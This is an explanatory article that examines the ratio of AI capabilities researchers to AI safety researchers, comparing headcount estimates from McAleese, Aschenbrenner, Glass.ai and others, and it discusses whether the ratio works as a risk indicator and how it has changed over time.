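# The ratio of AI capabilities researchers to AI safety researchers as an indicator of risk

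## What is the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers supposed to show?

The ratio of artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities researchers to AI safety researchers compares the number of people who make AI systems more powerful with the number who try to keep those systems from doing serious harm. By 2022 and 2023, people worried about AI were quoting ratios mostly between 30 to 1 and 1,000 to 1, usually as a sign that something had gone wrong. Nearly all of these figures are rough guesses, and they do not all cover the same groups of people.

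Capabilities research is work whose main aim is to make AI systems do more, or do it faster or more cheaply. An engineer who finds a new way to connect the layers of a neural network so that it learns better from the same data does capabilities research. Safety research is work whose main aim is to prevent serious harm from AI systems. A scientist who tries to build a detector for whether a language model is answering honestly does technical safety research, because the work studies the system itself. Someone who drafts reporting rules for AI companies does non-technical safety research, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. "Alignment", a common term in this debate, strictly means getting AI systems to do what the people running them intend, though many writers use it for all technical safety research.

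The ratio divides the number of capabilities researchers by the number of safety researchers (C/S), so a higher ratio means relatively fewer people work on safety. Careful counts of safety researchers use full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person working full time, or several part-time workers whose hours add up to one full-time job, such as two people who each work 20 hours a week. The early figures for capabilities researchers are simple headcounts.

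### Where the early figures came from

The claim became well known through Leopold Aschenbrenner's March 2023 blog post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do any intellectual task a person can.) Aschenbrenner, who later worked on safety at OpenAI, noted that 30,000 people attended a single machine-learning conference, ICML, in 2021. Based on that figure, he thought it plausible that at least 100,000 researchers worked on machine learning and AI worldwide. He compared them with 300 alignment researchers, which gave a ratio of about 300 to 1.

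The two numbers in that ratio rest on very different evidence. The 300 matches an organisation-by-organisation count in McAleese (2022), *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, which drew on staff pages, questions to employees, scraped publications and LinkedIn. McAleese included only full-time or equivalent work aimed at reducing existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. This excluded work on bias and the safety of self-driving cars. The 100,000 is one man's extrapolation from conference attendance.

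The post also changes how it describes the 100,000. In the body they are people working on machine learning and AI "in total", but in the ratio they are all capabilities researchers. The difference matters a great deal, because a biologist who trains a network to count cells under a microscope might well attend ICML, yet her work doesn't bring dangerous AI noticeably closer. McAleese had already doubted the same figure, which appeared in a 2022 Twitter thread by Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In a footnote, McAleese argued that only people who advance the state of the art should count as capabilities researchers, which would make the total far lower, but did not estimate how much lower. If one in ten of the 100,000 qualified, Aschenbrenner's ratio would drop to about 33 to 1.

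Todd's own ratio was worse than Aschenbrenner's. He estimated that there were about ten safety groups of about ten researchers each, so 100 people against 100,000 or more, or 1,000 to 1. The improvement from 1,000 to 300 within a year is probably due more to McAleese's longer list of organisations than to hiring. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, which slightly reworked McAleese's list, gave a 90% confidence range of 110 to 552 FTEs in technical safety, with a mean of 267. Dividing 100,000 by each end of that range gives ratios from about 180 to 1 to about 900 to 1, without allowing for any error in the 100,000.

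Aschenbrenner gave separate guesses for the frontier labs, the companies then training the most capable models. He stressed that his guesses for DeepMind and Anthropic were weak. The last column below comes from dividing his numbers.

| Organisation, early 2023 | Alignment researchers | All staff | Staff per alignment researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 7 | about 400 | about 57 |
| DeepMind | 10 to 20 | over 1,000 | at least 50 to 100 |
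| Anthropic | 20 to 30 | somewhat over 100 | around 4 or 5 |
| Google Brain | almost none | no figure | no meaningful ratio |

These figures only approximate C/S ratios. "All staff" includes lawyers, recruiters and the alignment researchers themselves. The OpenAI row covers only the team for "scalable alignment", the problem of controlling systems whose work people can no longer check, while the Anthropic row also includes people who study what goes on inside neural networks. Still, every lab with a usable figure has a lower ratio in the table than the world as a whole, and Anthropic's is lower by a factor of more than fifty. For anyone who thinks the danger comes from a few frontier companies, this table matters much more than the worldwide figure of 300 to 1.

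A different figure appeared in the same month, in a talk on 9 March 2023 by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology. Harris put the gap at 30 to 1, comparing people building AI and doing "gain of function research" on it with people working on safety. "Gain of function" is a virology term for experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous. Harris named no source for the ratio. On its page for the talk, *The AI Dilemma*, the Center claims 3.6 million views.

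The 30 to 1 figure was described differently after a later talk. Omoro's *Tristan Harris at the AI for Good Global Summit* reports it as the gap between people publishing papers on AI capabilities and people publishing on safety. This may be the original sense, since people who publish papers are easier to count than researchers, but neither Harris in the first talk nor Omoro in the report of the second gives an earlier source for the number. By 2026 the ratio was about money. Shortform's *#1079*, a summary of a podcast interview with Harris, reports that $2,000 goes to making AI more powerful for every $1 that goes to safety, and credits the estimate to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The two ratios measure different quantities, so comparing them can't show that things got worse.

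An older ratio, from *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (Gooen and Shovelain, 2015), compares amounts of remaining research instead of numbers of researchers. The paper defines the "friendliness ratio" as the research still needed to build a "friendly" AI, one with values that humans would favour, divided by the research still needed to build a general AI of any sort. In one of its examples, 2,000 units of friendliness research and 20 units of general research remain, so the ratio is 100. A project that produced 20 units of friendliness research and 1 unit of general research would fall short of that ratio and, by the paper's reckoning, make the problem worse.

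Gooen and Shovelain put safety in the numerator, the reverse of the later convention, and measured research rather than people. Their numbers were invented for illustration, but they gave a threshold, which all the headcounts lack. On their assumptions, whether the first general AI is friendly depends on which body of research is finished first, so the ratio has to reach a definite value. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Harris named a ratio that would be good enough, so a reader of the 2023 figures can't tell whether 50 to 1 or 5 to 1 is safe.

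### Three uses of one number

People who quote the ratio are usually doing one of three things with it, and it is easy to slide between them.

Aschenbrenner was mainly complaining about priorities. He wanted billion-dollar safety efforts on the scale of the American programme for covid vaccines, and he used the ratio of 300 to 1 to show how far existing efforts fell short. Even if the true ratio had been 30 to 1, his complaint would have been nearly as strong. He did not blame the labs, and wrote that OpenAI would have loved to hire more alignment researchers but could not find enough good ones. He also did not treat the ratio as a measure of danger. He wrote that reading the research had alarmed him more than the numbers had, and he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within 20 years at about 5%. He saw the large machine-learning community as a pool of potential recruits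 for safety research.

Todd was arguing about the value of one more person. Some people had suggested that AI safety was saturated, and he answered that the field had only about 100 researchers. McAleese gave the underlying principle that the value of extra work in an area is proportional to how neglected the area is. The usual reason is that the first people into a field take the most promising problems, so each later arrival adds less. This argument depends on how many people already work on safety and how quickly the good problems run out, so the number of capabilities researchers barely matters to it. McAleese's own data on how quickly problems run out fit the argument poorly. A model fitted to posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, implied that doubling the number of authors doubles the number of posts, with no sign of crowding. McAleese warned that more posts need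 not mean faster progress, which is surely right. But if progress did grow in proportion to the number of researchers, the 400th would add as much as the 40th.

The ratio is also used as an indicator of risk. Harris came close to this when he followed his 30 to 1 figure with the analogy of an aeroplane half of whose engineers see at least a 10% chance that everyone aboard will die. *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page, explicitly lists the ratio as evidence in a table headed "Risk Assessment", where the researcher shortage is rated "Critical" and the trend "Worsening". On this view, a higher ratio means more danger, and lowering it would make everyone safer. The complaint about priorities and the case for one more researcher don't depend on that claim, which needs much more support than a large ratio.

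### What an indicator of risk has to do

An indicator of AI risk should be measurable, change when the risk changes, and be hard to improve without reducing the risk. Blood pressure is a decent model for this. Two nurses who measure it properly get about the same reading, it tends to be higher in people who are more likely to have a stroke, and lowering it makes a stroke less likely.

Safety researchers can be counted tolerably well, but capabilities researchers are hard to count. McAleese first estimated that there were 93 non-technical safety researchers. A commenter went through the same organisations, removed people who did not focus on AI safety, added a few whom McAleese had missed, and arrived at about 55. That is a large gap for two people looking at the same organisations, but it is less than a factor of two. Disagreement over who counts as a capabilities researcher could easily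 change that count by a factor of ten.

Whether the ratio moves with the risk depends on who joins and leaves the field. If 50,000 more scientists took up machine learning to count cells and grade fruit, the ratio would climb from 333 to 500 on Aschenbrenner's method, but the danger would hardly change. The ratio would stay the same if ten people at a frontier lab found a way to train far more capable models on the same hardware, even though the danger might change a lot. Counting only researchers at frontier labs would fix the first problem but not the second.

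Managers and governments should worry about the last test in particular, because a published indicator soon becomes a target. By Aschenbrenner's figures, OpenAI in early 2023 had 7 alignment researchers and 393 other staff, a ratio of 56 to 1. If the company had moved 40 people who stop chatbots from producing offensive text into a department called Safety, the ratio would have dropped to under 8 to 1 without anyone's job changing. Aschenbrenner considered that kind of work much easier than controlling systems smarter than their supervisors. What counts as safety work was already in dispute in 2022, when a commenter doubted that even the 10 OpenAI researchers on McAleese's list all worked on long-term risks.

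The ratio can also overstate progress when the new safety hires are genuine. Another commenter on McAleese's post cited Price's law, a rule of thumb that half of a field's output comes from the square root of its number of contributors, or 20 people in a field of 400. Doubling the safety field to 800 would halve the ratio, but the group producing half the output would grow only from 20 to about 28. The rule is crude, and it conflicts with McAleese's finding that the number of posts rises in step with the number of authors. Still, it is a reason not to assume that halving the ratio doubles safety.

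Three other measures could be used instead of the ratio. The headcount of safety researchers leaves out capabilities researchers, on the view that a problem needs a certain number of people regardless of how many are working on something else. Accumulated person-years, where one person-year is one FTE working for one year, measure all the effort so far. A field of 300 people who have each worked for ten years has accumulated 3,000 person-years, and doubling its staff does not immediately double that total. Compute share is the fraction of a lab's computing power that goes to safety research, and it matters most where researchers have more experiments in mind than hardware to run them on.

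## How many people work on AI safety, and how many on capabilities?

The fullest public counts of AI safety researchers come from Stephen McAleese. He counted about 400 full-time equivalents for 2022 and about 1,100 when he repeated the count in 2025.

### McAleese's two counts

McAleese lists the organisations that work on AI safety, estimates how many FTEs each has, and adds up the estimates. In 2022 he gave each organisation a low, a middle and a high figure and noted how confident he was. To include people who work alone, he also looked up everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum in the previous six months. This added about 80 people, including independent researchers, academics and trainees. The total came to roughly 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

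Each entry in such a list takes a lot of judgement. For the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that studies AI from many angles, McAleese first guessed 10 FTEs in 2022, with a range from 5 to 70. After readers objected, he cut this to 5, and then to 4. In 2025 he entered 25. Someone who works at the centre replied that perhaps a quarter of those people dealt with the risks of very advanced AI, which would make it about 6. Most of the apparent growth from 4 to 25 came from counting different people.

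For the 2025 count, McAleese searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. He then estimated the staff at each organisation from its website, team pages, LinkedIn profiles and the names on publications, and described each estimate as an intuitive guess. The estimates total 620 technical FTEs at 68 active organisations and 489 non-technical FTEs at 45 organisations, which he rounds to 600 and 500.

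The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, is the largest technical employer on the list, with 50 technical FTEs and another 25 in governance. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. More than half of the technical organisations have five FTEs or fewer, and a few consist of one person.

In 2022 McAleese counted only work against existential risk, but his 2025 list also includes groups that work on AI security, robustness, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Some of the apparent doubling from 300 to 620 therefore comes from a looser definition.

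### What the counts leave out

The most serious complaint about the 2025 count came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley. He argued that McAleese had counted the people who work at AI safety organisations rather than the people who work on AI safety. Many university researchers do safety work without using the label. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of someone who studies language models, divides her time between ordinary performance tests and new alignment methods, and isn't included in his count at all.

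Leaving out part-time safety work affects the ratio more than the headcount, because a researcher who does some safety work is still counted as a whole person among the 100,000 machine-learning researchers on the capabilities side. If 5,000 of them spend a tenth of their time on safety, that would add 500 FTEs, almost as many as McAleese found in the whole technical field. Nobody knows whether the true figure is 50 or 2,000, but including it would lower the ratio.

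The list also misses whole organisations. Its only technical group in China is a laboratory at Peking University with 10 FTEs, but the Berkeley researcher said that many more exist, including some that openly call themselves AI safety groups. Another reader believed that dozens of organisations were missing. If 40 are missing, and they are as small as most of the groups on the list, they would add 200 FTEs.

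Mistakes in individual lines matter less because they partly cancel out. Two lines may be too low. The Berkeley researcher put his own centre's technical staff at 18, where McAleese had 10, and someone else thought Google DeepMind's safety team had at least 40 people, where McAleese had 30. But Apart Research, which runs research sprints and supports new researchers, appears twice in the technical table, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40, which McAleese said was probably a mistake. Correcting all three gives a total of 628 if the entry of 10 is removed, or 598 if the entry of 40 is removed.

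One reader used McAleese's revisions to estimate how many people the latest count missed. McAleese's 2022 data implied that fewer than 50 people did technical safety research in 2016, while the 2025 data implied more than 100. If every new count adds people who had already been in the field for years, the latest one must be missing people too. The reader guessed that the true figure was 50% to 100% higher, which would mean 930 to 1,240 technical FTEs.

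The argument is clever, but part of the revision comes from a change in method. The 2025 model assumes that each organisation has always had the staff it has now, so it gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. The 2022 model had each organisation start small and grow steadily. McAleese conceded that the early numbers in the new version were too high. The size of the revision is therefore a poor guide to how many people are missing today. Still, the missing academics and Chinese groups would all add to the count, so 620 is more likely to be too low than too high.

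The non-technical total of 489 is much less reliable. At broad institutes like the Leverhulme Centre, McAleese had to guess what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety, and he accepted that some of his guesses were too high. He lists 10 governance FTEs each at OpenAI and DeepMind and none at Anthropic, though Anthropic plainly employs people who work on policy. His largest entry is the European AI Office, the European Union's AI regulator, with 50. A regulator's staff do reduce risk, but it is odd to compare them with engineers in a ratio.

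McAleese's count of safety researchers also leaves out at least some trainees. Fellowships that train people for AI safety research expected to graduate between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows in 2026. If each fellow worked for three months, which will be wrong for many programmes, they would contribute 500 to 625 person-years. McAleese lists MATS, one of the best-known programmes, at 20 FTEs, so he can't be counting all of its fellows. Leaving them out is defensible, because most are juniors who take up senior researchers' time. But a count of capabilities researchers that starts from conference attendance includes graduate students, so the two counts treat beginners differently.

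As of spring 2026, there seemed to be no newer count of the whole field. That April, someone reviewing the field's hiring problems listed a reliable 2026 estimate among the things people should publish.

### Safety staff at four frontier labs

A newer count covers the biggest companies. For her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (reprinted in Mint), Olson (2026) asked the frontier labs how many of their people work on safety, and they refused to tell her. She then asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to investigate. Its software searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources, and identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees in total, so safety staff made up about 3.4%.

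Anthropic had 119 of the 373. The other three labs shared the remaining 254, and the column doesn't divide them any further.

Glass.ai deliberately defined safety staff broadly. As Mint's reprint explains, it included people who make AI tools secure or stop them from feeding a user's delusions, as well as people who work on alignment. It also included staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. Bug bounty participants don't fit well in a count of full-time staff. But the count misses people who keep their jobs off the internet, and Olson herself called the estimate rough.

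OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low, but declined to give better ones. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. Anthropic said safety was part of every key team's work, and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose "day job is reducing risks from advanced AI". xAI didn't respond.

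The first point is weak, because an engineer who spends one day a month on a safety check is still a capabilities engineer. The second is stronger, since a researcher whose day job is reducing the risks of advanced AI belongs in the count on any sensible definition. Anthropic may well be right that the true figure is higher. But it knows the number, and the labs benefit from looking careful, so its claim is weak evidence unless it gives the number. Even if Anthropic had twice as many safety staff as Glass.ai found, the four labs would have 492 safety staff in total, with about 21 other employees for each, compared with about 28 on the published numbers.

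McAleese's figures for the same companies are far lower. His 2025 list has a total of 85 technical FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and none at xAI. Glass.ai found more than four times as many. Adding the 20 governance FTEs that McAleese lists at OpenAI and DeepMind raises his total to only 105.

The difference between the two counts is easiest to examine at Anthropic, because both include it. McAleese counted 40 safety staff there in September 2025, and Glass.ai counted 119 in March 2026. Some of that difference is real hiring. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, citing the company's filing for its stock-market listing, that its headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and the end of September 2026. At a steady pace, that is nearly 60% every six months. If the safety teams grew at the same rate, they would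 have gone from 40 people in September to about 63 in March, and Glass.ai's figure is still almost twice that.

Different definitions probably explain the rest. McAleese looked for teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. At the large labs, he estimated their size partly from research agendas and publications. This method would easily miss someone who runs the filters that block questions about nerve agents, because she may never publish a paper, but a search of job titles would find her. Her work is meant to prevent serious harm, but it may not address how to control a system more capable than its makers, which is what most people who quote the ratio worry about.

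The gap is wider at the other labs, at 254 against 45. OpenAI's recent history makes McAleese's low figure of 15 believable. In 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team of about 20 members to work on controlling AI much more capable than people, then dissolved it within a year. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. OpenAI can have few people working on controlling such AI and still be truthful when it says that it has large and growing teams working on safety in general.

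So the choice of definition changes the safety count at the labs by a factor of about four. The count for the technical field as a whole is less uncertain, since even a pessimistic assumption about what McAleese left out only doubles his total.

### Counting the capabilities researchers

The usual figure for the capabilities side is still 100,000 machine-learning researchers, which Aschenbrenner's ratio of 300 to 1 relies on. That guess dates from 2022, and the field has surely grown since, so dividing it by a 2025 safety count understates the ratio. If the field has only doubled, the ratio of all machine-learning researchers to McAleese's 620 is about 320 to 1.

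The more basic problem is that the 100,000 includes people like the biologist who counts cells. Nobody has a number for the narrower group McAleese preferred, the people who advance the state of the art. The ratio to his 620 would be about 16 to 1 if they make up a tenth of the total, and under 2 to 1 if they make up a hundredth.

People at leading conferences are a narrower group. Dividing the 30,000 people at ICML in 2021 by 620 gives a ratio of about 48 to 1. But attendance is a poor measure of research, because recruiters and curious students attend too. Counting authors would be better, since each has at least contributed to work that reviewers accepted.

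A count of authors would still miss some capabilities researchers. According to Mint's reprint of the column, the frontier labs typically refuse to share details of how they develop their strongest models. An engineer at one of these labs who makes a training run twice as efficient may never write it up and so wouldn't be counted, while an academic who publishes small improvements to crop forecasting twice a year would be. The count would also miss part of the safety field, which publishes a good deal of its work on the Alignment Forum instead of at conferences. A fair conference ratio would have to divide capabilities authors by safety authors at the same conference, rather than everyone at ICML by everyone on McAleese's list.

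Anyone who thinks the danger comes from a few companies would naturally count the frontier labs' staff, but even the total number of employees is uncertain. *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, 2026), an organisation chart last updated in July 2026, puts OpenAI's staff at roughly 4,500. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* gives 10,021 for June 2026.

The lower figure is much more credible. Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, classes OpenAI as a financial services company and puts its 2023 staff at 2,811. Aschenbrenner put it at about 400 early that year. OpenAI grew quickly during 2023, but it is very unlikely to have grown sevenfold. Vendors' estimates for AI companies are often higher than the numbers in the press, perhaps because they count contractors or people who exaggerate their connection to a famous company. Glass.ai, which relied partly on LinkedIn profiles, may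 have the same problem.

The 4,500 may also be out of date. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to almost double its headcount that year (Tetley, 2026, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*). Republic World's *OpenAI Plans to Double Workforce to 8,000 by 2026* gives the report's figures as about 4,500 employees at the time and around 8,000 by the end of the year. Steady hiring at that rate would have brought the company to about 6,000 by July, so either OpenAI had fallen well behind its plan or the July chart repeated an old figure.

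Anthropic's headcount has to be estimated from its finances. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and revenue per employee of $6.6 million over the last twelve months. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 5,000 employees. Adding revenue from the last three months of 2025, so that both figures cover the same period, would raise the estimate a little. If the company used its average headcount over the year, the number at the end of September would be higher still. Working back from 5,000 at the growth rate in the company's filing gives about 3,000 in March 2026, when the column appeared.

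Mint's reprint mentions a DeepMind workforce of about 4,000. Adding 4,500 at OpenAI and 3,000 at Anthropic gives 11,500 without xAI. By this rough count, Glass.ai's total of "more than 11,000" is about right or slightly low.

Staff totals for different labs aren't quite comparable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI companies, warns about this in its notes on staff numbers. For Google, it counts only the main AI division, Google DeepMind. Many OpenAI employees are in support jobs, but the people who do those jobs for Google's AI may work elsewhere in Google. Including support staff such as lawyers can therefore raise OpenAI's ratio more than DeepMind's. Google's total can also be too low because some people who work on AI there aren't in DeepMind.

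### How many lab employees do research?

Most of the 11,000 are probably not capabilities researchers. *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, a Financial Express article on Anthropic's published study of its own workforce, reports that technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of the company's staff in a year. Anthropic was still hiring technical people, but sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. If 56% holds for all four labs, they have about 6,200 technical employees, including technical safety staff.

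Even the category of technical staff is too broad to measure capabilities work. Epoch AI analyzed job advertisements and found that sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions over a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Much of the increase was in technical jobs that help clients use AI. An engineer who connects Claude to an insurance company's database, for example, has a technical job but isn't making Claude more capable. Open positions reflect planned hiring, so the share of current staff in such jobs is probably lower, but it is clearly not small.

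Some engineers build apps, billing systems and internal tools, and nobody outside the labs knows how many. A guess that between a third and two-thirds of the technical staff do capabilities research gives 2,000 to 4,000 people at the four labs. This estimate is weak because it applies one company's figures to all four and then multiplies by a fraction that has little support. It is still a better denominator than 11,000, which is certainly wrong as a count of researchers.

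It also leaves out every other company that trains large models, including Meta and all Chinese developers. McAleese lists 5 technical safety FTEs at Meta. Epoch AI doesn't yet cover Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese developers, because it lacks data. Including these companies would add thousands of people to the capabilities count and an unknown but probably smaller number to the safety count.

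### The ratio under different definitions

The table gives the ratios of these counts, all as C/S. Every figure for "other staff" excludes the safety staff in the next column.

| Capabilities side | Safety side | Ratio | Main problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All machine-learning researchers, 100,000 | McAleese's technical FTEs, 620 | about 160 to 1 | Very broad group against a narrow one, and years apart |
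| All machine-learning researchers, 100,000 | McAleese's technical and non-technical FTEs, 1,109 | about 90 to 1 | Policy staff on the safety side only |
| People at ICML in 2021, 30,000 | McAleese's technical FTEs, 620 | about 48 to 1 | Many attendees do no capabilities research |
| A tenth of machine-learning researchers, 10,000 | McAleese's technical FTEs, 620 | about 16 to 1 | The tenth is an assumption |
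| Other staff at four labs, about 10,900 | McAleese's technical FTEs at those labs, 85 | about 130 to 1 | All jobs against one kind of research |
| Other staff at four labs, about 10,600 | Glass.ai's safety staff, 373 | about 28 to 1 | Includes sales, legal and support |
| Other technical staff at four labs, about 5,800 | Glass.ai's safety staff, 373 | about 16 to 1 | Applies Anthropic's technical share to every lab |
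| Capabilities researchers at four labs, 2,000 to 4,000 | Glass.ai's safety staff, 373 | about 5 to 11 to 1 | Researchers against a generous safety count |
| Capabilities researchers at four labs, 2,000 to 4,000 | McAleese's technical FTEs at those labs, 85 | about 24 to 47 to 1 | Weak estimate on the capabilities side |

The highest ratio in the table is about thirty times the lowest, although all of them use figures that a reasonable person might quote. The two results of 16 to 1 match by coincidence, since one depends on an invented figure of one tenth and the other on Anthropic's share of technical staff.

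The familiar ratio of 160 to 1 is among the worst comparisons. It compares a 2022 worldwide headcount for capabilities, which includes part-timers and beginners, with McAleese's 2025 estimate of full-time equivalents at specialist safety organisations. Counting the safety workers McAleese missed would lower the ratio, and updating the capabilities figure would raise it. Counting only the capabilities workers who advance the state of the art would lower it again, probably by much more than the other two corrections together.

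Glass.ai's 28 to 1 is a fairer comparison in most respects, because both numbers come from one firm and cover the same companies at about the same time. It mixes different jobs, though, and counts salespeople on the capabilities side. Hiring 1,000 of them would raise the ratio from 28 to about 31 without adding any researchers. The ratio for technical staff only, 16 to 1, avoids most of this problem and is probably the best estimate possible from public numbers with a broad definition of safety. However, some of the 373 safety staff may not be technical.

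The last row is the most relevant for someone whose main worry is losing control of a very capable system, because it compares researchers on each side at the companies that train the strongest models. It is also the least certain of the lab ratios. The count of 85 safety researchers is several months older than the staff totals used to estimate the number of capabilities researchers, and McAleese may have undercounted DeepMind by 10 or more. If the four labs had 120 safety researchers, the ratio would fall to between about 17 to 1 and 33 to 1.

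The definition also changes how far Anthropic appears to be ahead of its rivals. Anthropic had an estimated 3,000 employees in March 2026, which by Glass.ai's count is about 24 other staff for each safety worker. The other three labs together have around 30, so Anthropic hardly differs from them on this measure. By McAleese's narrower count, Anthropic has about 74 other staff per technical safety researcher and OpenAI has about 300. Whether Anthropic's staffing appears to support its reputation for safety therefore depends on which count is used.

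The labs could easily settle this question if each published, for the same date, how many full-time-equivalent staff work mainly on capabilities research, how many work mainly on safety research, and how it counted people who do both. Better surveys from outside won't settle it, because a LinkedIn profile rarely shows whether a "member of technical staff" trains models or tests them for danger.

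## Has the ratio been getting better or worse?

The ratio of published papers on capabilities to those on safety has improved a great deal since 2020, but the ratio of researchers has barely moved across the whole field and has probably got worse at the frontier labs.

The ratio improves only when safety grows faster than capabilities. A growth factor is the final number divided by the starting number, and the rule is:

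new ratio = old ratio × (growth factor of C ÷ growth factor of S)

Suppose a field has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, a ratio of 100 to 1. If the number of capabilities researchers grows by half to 15,000 and the number of safety researchers triples to 300, the ratio falls to 50 to 1. If capabilities researchers increase by the same amount but safety researchers grow by only a fifth, to 120, the ratio rises to 125 to 1. The ratio can improve even as the gap in numbers widens. In the first case, the gap grows from 9,900 to 14,700 people.

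### Headcount across the field

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to his 2025 data and found that the number of technical safety FTEs grew 21% a year between 2010 and 2025. At that rate the number doubles about every 3.6 years.

McAleese's estimates of 300 technical FTEs for 2022 and 620 for 2025 come from datasets with different definitions and lists of organisations, so the 27% annual growth between them isn't a reliable measure of the field's growth. The model he built in 2022 predicted 484 for 2025, or about 17% growth a year. He treats the gap between 484 and 620 as the old model's error, but part of it must come from his wider search in 2025, so we can't conclude from it that the field outgrew his forecast.

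On the 2025 list, organisations that already existed in 2022 have about 400 technical FTEs, a third more than he counted at the time. Growth from 400 to the list's total of 620 is only about 16% a year. This is probably too low, because the list uses each organisation's 2025 staff count for every year and so leaves out hiring at places like Anthropic. The true rate since 2022 is most likely between 16% and 27%.

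Growth may also be slowing. On the 2025 list, organisations founded in 2023 have 136 technical FTEs, those founded in 2024 have 83, and those founded in 2025 have 24. When one reader suggested that growth was starting to flatten, McAleese replied that he had compiled the data in September, before all of the year's new organisations had appeared. That explains some of the drop in 2025 but not the drop in 2024.

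His non-technical count rose from about 100 to 489, but 294 of those people work at organisations that existed by 2022. Much of the increase therefore comes from hiring at those organisations, or from his having missed them, left them out or counted them differently before. He also notes that 45 researchers used the label "AI governance" on Google Scholar in 2022 and that more than 300 use it now. Researchers choose their own labels, so some of those who added this one may already have been doing the same work.

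There seems to be no yearly headcount of capabilities researchers, and conference papers are the most usable substitute. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) collected the main-programme papers of ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The total rose from 6,946 in 2020 to 20,160 in 2025, about 24% a year. If the capabilities workforce grew that fast while safety FTEs grew 21% a year, the ratio rose by about 2% a year, which is too little to detect with data this rough.

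Since 2022, the number of papers has grown faster than the number of safety FTEs, by a factor of 2.34 in three years. Safety FTEs grew by a factor of 2.07 using McAleese's two headline numbers, or 1.55 using the 2025 list alone. On these figures, the ratio rose by between 13% and 50%.

Paper counts may exaggerate the growth of the workforce, because each researcher may write more papers than before. A much wider count, in *The state of global AI research* from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, grew more slowly. It covers AI articles with English titles and abstracts. The number of these articles grew 121% between 2017 and 2022, or about 17% a year, which would mean that the ratio fell by about 3% a year. The field-wide headcount ratio has probably risen or fallen by less than half, and nobody can be sure which.

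### Headcount at the frontier labs

The frontier labs have grown much faster than the AI safety field. Between early 2023 and March 2026, OpenAI went from about 57 staff per safety researcher, by Aschenbrenner's figures, to about 300, by McAleese's. Anthropic went from 4 or 5 to about 75 by McAleese's count, or to about 25 by Glass.ai's much broader count.

Sales and support staff explain part of this, since both companies now sell to large businesses. We can exclude them by again assuming that 56% of Anthropic's staff are technical and that between a third and two-thirds of those do capabilities research. That gives 560 to 1,120 capabilities researchers, or about 5 to 9 for each of the 119 safety staff in Glass.ai's count. In early 2023 Anthropic had only 3 or 4 other employees of any kind for each alignment researcher, so it had at most 3 or 4 capabilities researchers per safety researcher.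 The same calculation for OpenAI, using McAleese's figure of 15 safety researchers, gives 56 to 112 capabilities researchers per safety researcher, compared with at most 56 in 2023.

These are weak estimates. Anthropic says that 119 is far too low, and if the true number is twice as high, its ratio is between 2 and 5 to 1 and may not have risen. OpenAI's ratio may not have risen either if McAleese missed half of its safety researchers. But under Glass.ai's broad definition, Anthropic would also have had more safety staff in 2023, which would make the rise in its ratio steeper. The ratio more likely than not got worse at both companies, although both hired more safety researchers.

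### Safety's share of conference papers

Conference papers show a large improvement. Silva had a language model read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 and sort them into four classes (safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, and general machine learning). Silva instructed the model to label doubtful papers as safety or ethics, because a later check could remove papers but not restore them. The model labeled 3,172 papers as safety. Another version of the model reread those papers with a much longer prompt and scored whether safety was a side note, one of two equal goals, or the main goal. Silva dropped the papers in which safety was a side note, which left 2,182.

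To test the labels, Silva ran samples through Gemma, a model from a different family. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics. Since most papers are plainly about neither, the models would often agree by chance, so Silva also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 for this question. The models agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note in the paper, with a kappa of only 0.46.

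One author then judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and sided with the study's label in 96 cases. The study's decision on whether to keep a paper was right in only 12 of 30 disputed cases, and in all 18 errors it kept a paper it should have dropped. The second reading probably removed many of these papers. Nobody checked papers on which the models agreed, so any mistakes the models share are still in the data.

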